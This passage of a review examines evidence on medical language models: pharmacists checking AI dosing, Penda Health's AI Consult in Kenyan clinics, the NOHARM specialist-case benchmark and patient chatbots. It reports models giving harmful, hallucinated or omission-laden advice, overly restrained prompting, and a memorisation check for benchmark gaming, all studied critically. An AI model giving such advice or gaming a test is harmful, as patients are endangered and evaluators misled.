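But a pharmacist's involvement does not remove every risk. In the Singapore study, pharmacists caught 52% of dosing errors alone and only 43% with the model. This could be chance, or they may have trusted the model when it gave a wrong dose or did not mention one. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that Claude's training had not focused on current dosing guidelines. When they gave Claude the hospital's own drug guidelines through retrieval, its overall accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, so the pharmacists used the version without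 them.

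## A decision-support tool in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, have used a language model with real patients since February 2024, whereas the pharmacists in Singapore used one on invented cases. Penda's tool, AI Consult, comments on a patient's electronic notes during the visit.

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a year's supervised internship. They diagnose and prescribe independently, often with no senior colleague to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first tried ordinary software that displayed fixed reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from about 40%, the national baseline, to more than 90%, although the company was also working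 on quality in other ways. Many conditions still had no reminders, so Penda turned to a language model.

### How AI Consult works

In the first version, a clinician clicked a button and chose a type of feedback, such as a full consultation or a management plan. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then generated the feedback from the clinician's notes. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. The researchers advised against relying on a button, because overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice when they need it.

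The second version, introduced in January 2025, needs no click. The records software calls the model whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moves on. After some early delays, replies took less than three seconds on average. They come in three colours:

- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
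- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern, such as missing vital signs. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up message before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda's prompt describes its clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of green, yellow and red cases. A summary is cheaper and faster than searching full documents, but the model has to rely on its training for any rule the summary leaves out.

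The three main studies of AI Consult covered different versions:

| Study | When the visits took place | Version and model | Kenyan guidelines in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records review | July to September 2024 | Version 1, GPT-4o | No |
| Quality-improvement study | January to April 2025 | Version 2, GPT-4o | Yes, as a summary |
| Randomised trial | April to July 2025 | Version 2, GPT-4o (May 2025 release) | Yes, the prompt was meant to keep advice in line with them |

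### What reviewers found in the 2024 records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the first version for a full consultation. Thirty Kenyan doctors used Ministry of Health guidelines and their own judgement to compare the clinician's original notes, the model's advice and the final notes. Most records had only one reviewer.

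| Judgement | Visits | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's original notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
| The advice agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| The advice contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% |
| The advice included an actively harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice appeared, fully or partly, in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
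| The advice removed or reduced a risk in the original notes | 118 | 8.0% |

The paper's abstract says that the tool "fully mitigated" the risk in all 118 visits in the last row. According to the detailed results, it did so in 67 and only reduced the risk in the other 51. (This 67 is unrelated to the 67 visits with harmful advice in the final notes.)

A hallucination here meant invented or clinically wrong information. The model read "FGC", a Kenyan abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is not a concern at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

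The harmful recommendations in the 115 responses were mostly about treatment and diagnosis. Reviewers found inappropriate medicines in 54 responses, a missing critical diagnosis in 37, a wrong diagnosis in 17 and an unsafe dose in six. Some responses had more than one problem. The reviewers rated 37 responses as major concerns and 78 as minor. Penda's quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patients injured by the advice.

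Agweyu and colleagues summarise three real cases. In one, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. In another, the clinician rejected unsafe advice, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In the third, the model's advice reflected the wording of its prompt instead of what the patient needed. Hospitals that add local instructions to a prompt could have this last problem too, because a model may apply an instruction to patients it doesn't suit.

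The researchers write that inappropriate advice was often badly suited to Kenyan primary care, for example because it called for a test the clinic couldn't do or a medicine that wasn't on the local formulary. The study doesn't show how often the advice included off-formulary drugs, because the reviewers had no separate category for them. The reviewers judged that only seven of the 1,469 responses failed to suit the patient's circumstances or the available resources, but they may have recorded unavailable drugs as "inappropriate medication", or not as a problem at all.

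Even a few such suggestions could matter. Penda's clinicians told researchers that they lost confidence in the tool when it gave unsuitable advice. A clinician who has twice looked for a drug the clinic doesn't stock may well ignore the next suggestion, even a good one.

### How advice can match guidelines and still be harmful

All but 14 of the 1,469 responses agreed at least mostly with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses came from the group that agreed.

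One reason is that each response contained several paragraphs of advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. A reviewer could reasonably decide that a response mostly followed the guidelines and still find one dangerous sentence in it.

A model can also follow the guideline for the wrong illness. In one of the study's examples of poor diagnostic reasoning, a 28-year-old woman had pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and the model did not suggest a pregnancy test. Appendicitis can cause such pain, but so can a pregnancy outside the womb, which can rupture and cause fatal bleeding. A plan that correctly followed the guideline for appendicitis could therefore leave her in serious danger.

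The 99% figure also comes from a lenient measure, because the Kenyan reviewers judged whether the response as a whole fitted the guidelines. GPT-4o did far worse on CPGBench, where each reply had to contain one particular recommendation. Penda's patients also had mostly common problems, such as coughs and stomach complaints, on which guidelines in different countries probably agree more often.

Judgements of harm varied too. Before the second version's release, Penda's own quality team had checked 100 responses from the first version and found none unsafe. At the independent reviewers' rate of 7.8%, about eight of those responses would have contained something harmful. Penda's team may have missed some problems, or the independent reviewers may have been stricter. One of those reviewers raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

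### Which advice clinicians followed

Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 917 of the 1,469 visits (62%). Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, fully or partly, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The higher rate for harmful advice looks alarming because clinicians are supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

The 22% seems to include some visits in which the model gave no helpful guidance about the risk. Clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance in 362 visits, and the advice removed or reduced a risk in 118. On those figures, clinicians used about 25% of the helpful advice (118 of 480), which is still less than half the rate at which they used harmful advice.

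Clinicians seemed to adopt harmful advice more often than good advice, but their habit of changing nothing could alone explain much of this difference. When the researchers re-examined the cases marked as major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model approving a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would seem to have adopted harmful advice, while one who changed nothing after good advice would seem to have rejected it.

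The tool can still do harm by approving a mistake. A clinician who is unsure about a prescription might look it up or call a colleague, but may not bother once the tool has agreed with it. The study can't show how often this happened, because it had no comparison group and the reviewers had to infer clinicians' reasons for changes from the notes.

### Fewer errors, according to the raters

In the quality-improvement study, Penda randomly divided the clinicians within each of its 15 Nairobi County clinics into two groups. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, 57 clinicians had the second version of AI Consult and 49 formed the comparison group. For the comparison group, the tool ran silently, recording its alerts but not showing them.

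The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. They saw the notes without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. The main results cover visits from 1 March:

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits with the tool for each error avoided |
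|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

From these figures, treatment errors must have fallen from about 57% of visits to about 50%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. These are useful improvements, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. The treatment score also covered patient education and follow-up instructions, so many of those errors were probably not dangerous.

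When two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it probably didn't create the result.

A more serious problem is that the raters judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult asks clinicians for more detail, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If two clinicians gave the same patient the same drug, the one who explained the choice more fully could get a better score. The large improvement in history-taking might partly reflect questions that clinicians had always asked but not written down.

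OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, selected the 108 raters (29 of them from Kenya) and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the result. The researchers published their analysis code, but privacy rules prevent them from releasing the patient data, so outsiders can't fully check the numbers.

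### Coaching and missed alerts

The tool helped much less in its first month, when treatment errors were only 4.3% lower than in the comparison group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference.

Penda then improved the tool's reliability and began to promote it. Respected colleagues coached clinicians every week, and managers told each clinician how they ranked on resolving red alerts. By the end, about 20% of visits with the tool finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the comparison group. The 12.7% reduction is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might benefit very little.

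Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering some alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any kind was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% without it.

The alerts were informative but missed many treatment errors. Raters found such errors in 68% of visits whose last treatment check was red, and in 34% of those whose last check was green.

Putting a guideline summary in the prompt did not fully adapt the tool to Penda's clinics. During the first month, Penda had to revise the prompt because the tool was recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do. In a survey at the end of the study, one clinician asked for "locally available drugs" to be included, and another wanted Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. Korom and colleagues don't report how often the tool recommended an unavailable drug.

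Penda also reviewed 12 patient safety reports, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it. Each group included one death. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician. The tool had produced several red alerts in the background, but the clinician could not see them. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died even though AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw any.

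Penda found no report in which the tool had created a new danger, but in three the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative. One of these involved a drug that is unsuitable in the first three months of pregnancy. The reports cover only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so they can't be used to estimate how often the tool's advice was harmful.

### The randomised trial

Penda's clinics then took part in a larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held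 stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which reported events counted as treatment failures, without knowing whether the patient's clinician had used the tool.

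Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), which works out at an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result suggests fewer failures with it.

The likely reason is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, a difference between clinics would look like an effect of the tool in the raw comparison.

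An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool, but the combined rate is higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs only because most of the patients treated with the tool attended Clinic A, where failures are more common.

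The trial's analysis dealt with this by allowing each clinic and each clinical officer to have a different underlying failure rate. The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and differences between individual clinicians may have contributed. With only 196 failures in total, a few busy clinicians with many failures can change a raw total considerably.

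The adjusted figure, a 23% reduction in the odds of failure, is the better estimate, but its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may not have reduced failures. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other group. That difference of 32 is four times the eight-patient difference in failures, so the missing patients could have affected the result.

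### Red alerts in the trial

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts:

| Rating of the advice | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The last two rows add up to 42, or 4.2%. This doesn't show that the second version was safer than the first, with its 7.8% rate of harmful advice, because the two studies had different reviewers and covered different kinds of output. The physicians in the trial reviewed only cases in which the tool had raised a serious concern, so a dangerous prescription that received a green tick would not have been in this sample.

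Clinicians followed the red-alert advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. They rated only 82 of the outputs neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice they considered safe. In most of these cases, the clinician had probably ignored good advice or used only part of it. Penda may therefore gain more from persuading clinicians to use the advice than from slightly improving it.

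Following all of the tool's advice automatically would still be a mistake. The 42 unsafe or inappropriate outputs also came with red alerts, so clinicians could not tell them from the good ones by colour.

### Better notes but no proven benefit to patients

The trial confirmed that clinicians write better notes with the tool. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Prescribing itself changed much less. The researchers assessed antibiotic treatment in 315 patients with a fever. Treatment was proper for 42% of those treated with the tool's help and 46% of the others, counting cases where no antibiotic was needed and none was given. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few patients the trial could have missed a real effect.

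Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of $0.15 per patient after adjustment, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. Cheaper drugs could explain the drop without any change in how often clinicians prescribed correctly. The $0.04 also leaves out the cost of building the tool and coaching people to use it.

Fewer judged errors might not produce healthier patients, for several reasons. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough recover whatever the clinician prescribes, and an unnecessary antibiotic usually does them no obvious harm. Other errors matter a great deal but are rare, or take longer than 14 days to have an effect. Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a clinician named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with a child's diagnosis that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. One such case could justify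 many unnecessary alerts, but it would barely change an average over thousands of patients.

Patients' reports can also be misleading. In the quality-improvement study, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better after eight days. The difference could be chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9%, against 12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted, so a tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could make patients less satisfied while improving their care.

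Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI Consult was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest. Their conclusion about benefit is well supported. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and an effect that large now looks unlikely.

Calling the tool safe requires more caution. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) to the tool. But the researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms, and that finding no difference between the groups doesn't prove they were equally safe. Penda runs regular audits and has better laboratories and supplies than many African clinics, so the tool could do more good or more harm elsewhere.

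Publicity for the trial emphasized the better decisions. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, left out the main result. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, was more careful, telling epocrates, a medical news and reference service, that turning such gains into measurable patient benefit was "much more challenging". Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

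## Potential harm in specialist consultation cases

A trial needs a very large number of patients to detect rare, serious harm. A cheaper way to look for it is to ask experts what could happen if a patient received exactly the care a model recommended. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM*, using real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in California.

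The doctors sent these questions as electronic consultations, in which a specialist gives advice from the patient's records without seeing the patient. Unlike examination questions, the cases contain distracting details and missing information. They are also difficult for a generalist almost by definition, since a generalist asked for help with each one.

### From a consultation to a list of options

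Wu and colleagues narrowed 16,399 consultations to 4,356 recent ones that a specialist had answered. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from the ten specialties that doctors had consulted most often, such as cardiology, dermatology and infectious diseases. Specialists reviewed each candidate and excluded it if any of them rejected it. The final benchmark, NOHARM, has ten cases per specialty.

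The reviewers made small changes to 61% of the cases. Some added missing details, and others made the recommendations less specific to one institution. The changes make the test fairer to a model that can't open the patient's chart, but they remove the local rules that models often get wrong.

The researchers then listed what a doctor might do in each case by asking eight language models for both good and bad recommendations. The models produced 17,278 options. Merging duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. A typical option is as specific as "order prednisone 20 mg PO daily for 5 days" (PO means by mouth).

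Three physicians independently rated every option, for a total of 12,747 annotations. They used a nine-point scale to rate whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, and options in the middle counted as uncertain. For 95.5% of the options they considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other. The physicians also rated how badly an inappropriate action, or the omission of an appropriate one, could hurt the patient.

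Under the first version's scoring rules, an error counted as severe only if all three raters had called it severe. Otherwise it was rated moderate or lower. This makes the severe category conservative, at least for the options on the list. The list may omit unusual mistakes that none of the eight models had produced.

The tested model is given the case and writes a treatment plan in ordinary prose. Several models then grade the plan by comparing it with the specialists' ratings, according to the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* page from ARISE, the research group behind NOHARM.

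### Scoring one case

The leaderboard page includes a sample answer about a patient who had a severe reaction during an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. The answer recommends urgently referring the patient to an allergist and withholding the next dose until the allergist approves it.

Suppose another model writes a less careful plan for this patient. The ratings and the plan in this table are invented:

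| Option | Experts' rating | In the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose until an allergist approves it | Appropriate, severe harm if omitted | No | Severe error of omission |
| Refer urgently to an allergist | Appropriate, moderate harm if omitted | Yes | No error |
| Explain which symptoms need emergency care | Appropriate, mild harm if omitted | Yes | No error |
| Prescribe a month of daily prednisone | Inappropriate, moderate harm if given | Yes | Moderate error of commission |

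A doctor who read this plan would probably notice the prednisone, a steroid that the patient doesn't need for a month. The missing instruction is easier to overlook because the plan already includes a referral. But if the next infusion comes before the allergist appointment, the patient could have a second, worse reaction.

The simplest NOHARM measure is the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error, and this case would count toward that share. Good advice elsewhere in the plan can't offset the error, although it can under HealthBench's points system.

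The first version also gave each case a safety score. Mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 5 and 25, and the total was capped at 25:

Safety = 1 − min(25, total weight of errors) / 25

The invented plan has errors worth 30, so its safety score is 0. If it had withheld the next dose, only the prednisone would count against it, and the score would be 0.8.

The latest version mainly uses a severity-weighted F1, with weights of 1, 8 and 24. In a simplified form of the calculation, the plan gets credit for the referral (8) and the advice on symptoms (1). The prednisone (8) lowers its precision and the missing hold (24) lowers its recall, which brings its F1 to 0.36. Without the weights, F1 would be 0.67, because the plan includes two of the three needed actions and two of its three recommendations are right.

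Wu and colleagues chose the weights partly because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of models. The weights aren't an estimate of how much worse a severe injury is than a mild one.

### The best and worst systems

The two main versions of the paper have different headline figures, partly because they measure different things:

| | First version (2025) | Latest version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
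| Test items | 100 cases | The same 100 cases and 1,000 variants |
| Systems in the main comparison | 31 | 20 language models and 4 clinical tools |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, worst system | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Share of errors that were omissions | 76.6% of all errors | More than 80% of severe errors |
| Physicians who took the test | 10 | 101 |

In an intermediate version, the figure for the worst of 28 models was 22.6%. Both the systems and the test items changed between versions, so the small rise doesn't mean models became more dangerous. The two figures for omissions also have different denominators.

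The worst system made a potentially severe error in 24.6% of cases, and the best in 2.9%. The researchers calculated that giving every patient no tests, treatment or referral could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice.

The four clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates of severe error. As a group, they also had a higher F1 than the best open-weight model and the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This fits the Oxford result, in which a small model did well once it had the hospital's guidelines. But the clinical tools may differ from the general models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that retrieval caused the difference.

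The 1,000 variants test whether a model's advice is stable. Physicians changed details of each case in ways that should not affect the right treatment, and every model did worse on the variants. Scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models. A hospital that tries a model on a few tidy cases could therefore overestimate the model, even if the cases are medically realistic.

Wu and colleagues kept some cases private so that developers could not train on them. To check that this would expose cheating, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both scored nearly perfectly on those and much worse on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern, which is reassuring after the doubts about *MedQA*.

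### Why omissions cause most of the severe errors

Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, meaning that they were more likely to leave out a needed action than to recommend a wrong one. The prescribing software that hospitals already use can warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a drug that isn't on the formulary, but only after someone has entered a drug, so it usually can't detect when a plan leaves out an urgent scan.

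Making a model more cautious can make this worse. The first version measured restraint, the share of recommended actions that were clearly appropriate rather than uncertain. OpenAI's models tended to score high on restraint, and o3 mini had the highest score of any model at 70.1%, but the group scored lower on safety and completeness than the other models.

The researchers then changed the prompts. One version told models to avoid harm at all costs and give no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary. The other told them to maximise benefit and minimise harm. When the prompt made the models less restrained, GPT-5, which was already restrained, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended more freely, became less safe. A moderate level of restraint was safest, so a hospital can't assume that fewer recommendations are safer.

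However, the test's design probably raises the share of omissions. A model gets only one reply, while a specialist can send another message the next day. The ratings are also based on the assumption that nobody else supplies the missing care. In the nivolumab example, a nurse at the infusion clinic might see the earlier reaction in the notes and hold the dose without being told. The 80% figure is good evidence that evaluators must check for missing care, but the share of omissions in ordinary practice could be quite different.

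A second model can catch some of what the first leaves out. In the latest version, models did an average of 2.6 percentage points better when they reviewed another model's plan than when they reviewed their own, but which model wrote the final answer mattered more.

### Do benchmark scores predict safety?

The first version compared models' NOHARM results with their scores on *MedQA* and on general AI benchmarks. The correlations with safety were between 0.61 and 0.64. Models with higher benchmark scores therefore tended to be safer, but the scores explained only about 40% of the variation in safety (the square of the correlation).

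Wu and colleagues conclude that common signs of a strong model, including its release date, size and benchmark scores, do not reliably predict safety. This is fair advice for a buyer, although a correlation above 0.6 is substantial. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 31 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.80. The models were not independent either, because several came from the same companies.

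The relationship is probably less useful for choosing among the leading models. The 31 systems ranged from small, cheap models to the best available in 2025, and a wide range of ability usually makes a correlation stronger. A hospital is more likely to compare models that all score above 95% on *MedQA*. A half-point difference between them amounts to only about six questions and is almost no help in predicting which model will fail to stop a dangerous infusion.

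The kind of product that scores best can depend on the test. On a set of 1,000 items from *MedQA* and HealthBench, general models, led by GPT-5, beat two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI. On NOHARM, clinical tools beat general models. The two comparisons did not use the same products and model versions, so they don't strictly show that the ranking reversed, but a hospital that relied on the first test might have rejected the kind of tool that did best on the second.

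### Physicians with and without a model

For the first version, ten internal medicine physicians answered a subset of 30 cases. They could use the internet and medical references but not AI. Their plans were less safe than the best model's and less complete than the average model's, but their restraint was about the same.

The latest version has a much stronger comparison, a randomised crossover trial with 101 generalist physicians from across the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

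- With conventional resources, the physician could not use AI.
- With AI assistance, the physician could chat with GPT-5.4.
- With any resource, the physician could use whatever they liked, including chatbots and clinical AI products.

The physicians' plans had a higher severity-weighted F1 in both conditions that allowed AI. Some physicians with access to AI never used it, and the gap was larger between those who used it and those who didn't. But this comparison wasn't randomised. Physicians who chose to use AI may have been more thorough in general, or may have used it for cases where it was most likely to help.

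The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored lower than many models did alone. Physicians using GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and those who sent more messages did no better.

The gain was small mainly because physicians often left out good advice GPT-5.4 had given them. They also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians and GPT-5.4.

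Doctors in this trial seem to have accepted too little of the model's advice, though people often worry that they will accept too much. Clinicians at Penda also left much of the tool's good advice unused. Only training staff to be sceptical could make this worse. It may help more to show doctors a short list of differences between the model's advice and their own plan, such as "the model would hold the next dose, and your plan doesn't mention it".

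The combined score is a theoretical upper limit, though, because a doctor in a clinic has no expert ratings to show which suggestions are worth adding. Every extra test or referral also takes time. The physicians may have considered some of the advice and left it out of a short written plan. This explanation is weaker here than it was for the Google study, because the physicians and the models received similar instructions to be complete, but it can't be ruled out.

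The trial also compared models with generalists on questions that generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist. This comparison is most relevant to places where a patient would otherwise wait months for an appointment or never get one. It doesn't show that a model can replace the specialist.

### How much the ratings can show

The raters judged what could happen if somebody followed a plan exactly, but no patient received any of this care. In practice, a doctor, a pharmacist or the patient might stop a harmful plan. Penda, for instance, found no patients injured by the harmful advice in its records. The 24.6% therefore does not estimate how many patients the worst system would injure.

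The cases come from outpatients with puzzling but mostly less urgent problems, so a model could do better on a simple sore throat and worse in an intensive care unit. The 1,000 variants also add less evidence than 1,000 separate cases would, because they rework the same 100 cases. A rate of 2.9% equals about three of those 100 cases, so one or two difficult patients could change the ranking of the leading systems.

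The ratings also reflect how doctors at American academic hospitals practise. Wu and colleagues tried to use specialists from different institutions for each case, which reduces the influence of any one hospital but not of American practice in general. An urgent referral to an allergist may be essential advice in California but useless at a rural Kenyan clinic with no allergist within a day's travel.

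Raters in the NOHARM study were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost. A plan could therefore get full marks for recommending an effective drug that the hospital doesn't stock or the patient can't afford. NOHARM tests for unsafe advice and missing care, but it can't show whether a model follows a formulary.

A version for another country would need a new panel of experts. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a group of language models to judge harm, which would be much cheaper than using physicians. But the Gemini models in the Google study followed American advice more closely than international advice, so similar models might have the same bias when judging harm.

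### Rankings in advertisements

Companies already use NOHARM to sell their products. AMBOSS's *AI Mode*, a page about the medical publisher's search tool, advertises first place among the 31 systems in NOHARM's first version. The company says it did not fund or help design the study. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026) reports that his company's product beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. He suggests that its physician review system helps catch omissions, but NOHARM did not compare the product with and without that review.

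Ranking first means less than these pages imply. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe error rates among the four clinical tools, so their order could be due to chance. Companies can also decline to take part, and one that expects a bad result has little reason to agree. For the first version, the researchers approached seven companies that sell clinical tools, and only two had a suitable connection and agreed to the test.

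The version that a company submits may also differ from the one doctors use. The researchers entered about a tenth of the benchmark into several public products by hand. Every product with both results scored lower by hand than through the company's automated connection. They ran the manual tests in April and May 2026 and the automated ones in May and June, so updates could explain some of the difference. A hospital would still be wise to repeat part of the test on the product its doctors will use.

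## Chatbots that advise patients directly

In Penda's clinics, a clinician could reject the tool's advice before it reached a patient, but no clinician screens what a chatbot tells someone who asks about their own health. Some mistakes, such as off-formulary suggestions, matter less in this setting because patients usually need a prescriber to get a prescription drug, so a doctor or pharmacist can still catch the error. But a patient can stop a medicine, change a dose, buy a chemical online or stay away from hospital without asking anyone.

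### A substitute for table salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors eventually found that he had been worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide that he bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the brain. Doctors once used it as a sedative, and bromism, the illness it causes, was common in the early 20th century.

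At first, the man told staff that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed a chloride level of 126, above the normal range of 98 to 108, according to El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025). Many laboratory machines misread bromide as chloride, which can explain a high result in someone avoiding chloride. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that he also had hallucinations and that doctors held him involuntarily in a psychiatric ward.

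The poisoning is well documented, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's account. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that his doctors could not verify the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it listed bromide among the substitutes and gave no specific health warning. The man's story is therefore plausible, but nobody knows what he asked. A pharmacist would probably have asked why he wanted a substitute. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so a correct answer about chemistry could have become dangerous when he applied it to food.

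When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as a sole source or use it for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI also said at the time that it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

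### Questions designed to produce bad answers

One case can't show how often chatbots give harmful advice. An audit in the journal BMJ Open, which HealthDay (2026) summarises, produced a striking percentage. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Ten questions each covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers:

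| Rating | Answers | Share of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 126 | 50.4% |
| Somewhat problematic | 75 | 30.0% |
| Highly problematic | 49 | 19.6% |

The researchers chose subjects with a lot of misinformation and wrote prompts to push the models towards false or harmful advice (Patient Safety Learning, 2026), so these figures do not mean that half of all chatbot health answers are bad. An invented example is "Which supplements work better than chemotherapy?", which assumes that some do. A good answer rejects that assumption, but a model trained to be helpful may supply a list.

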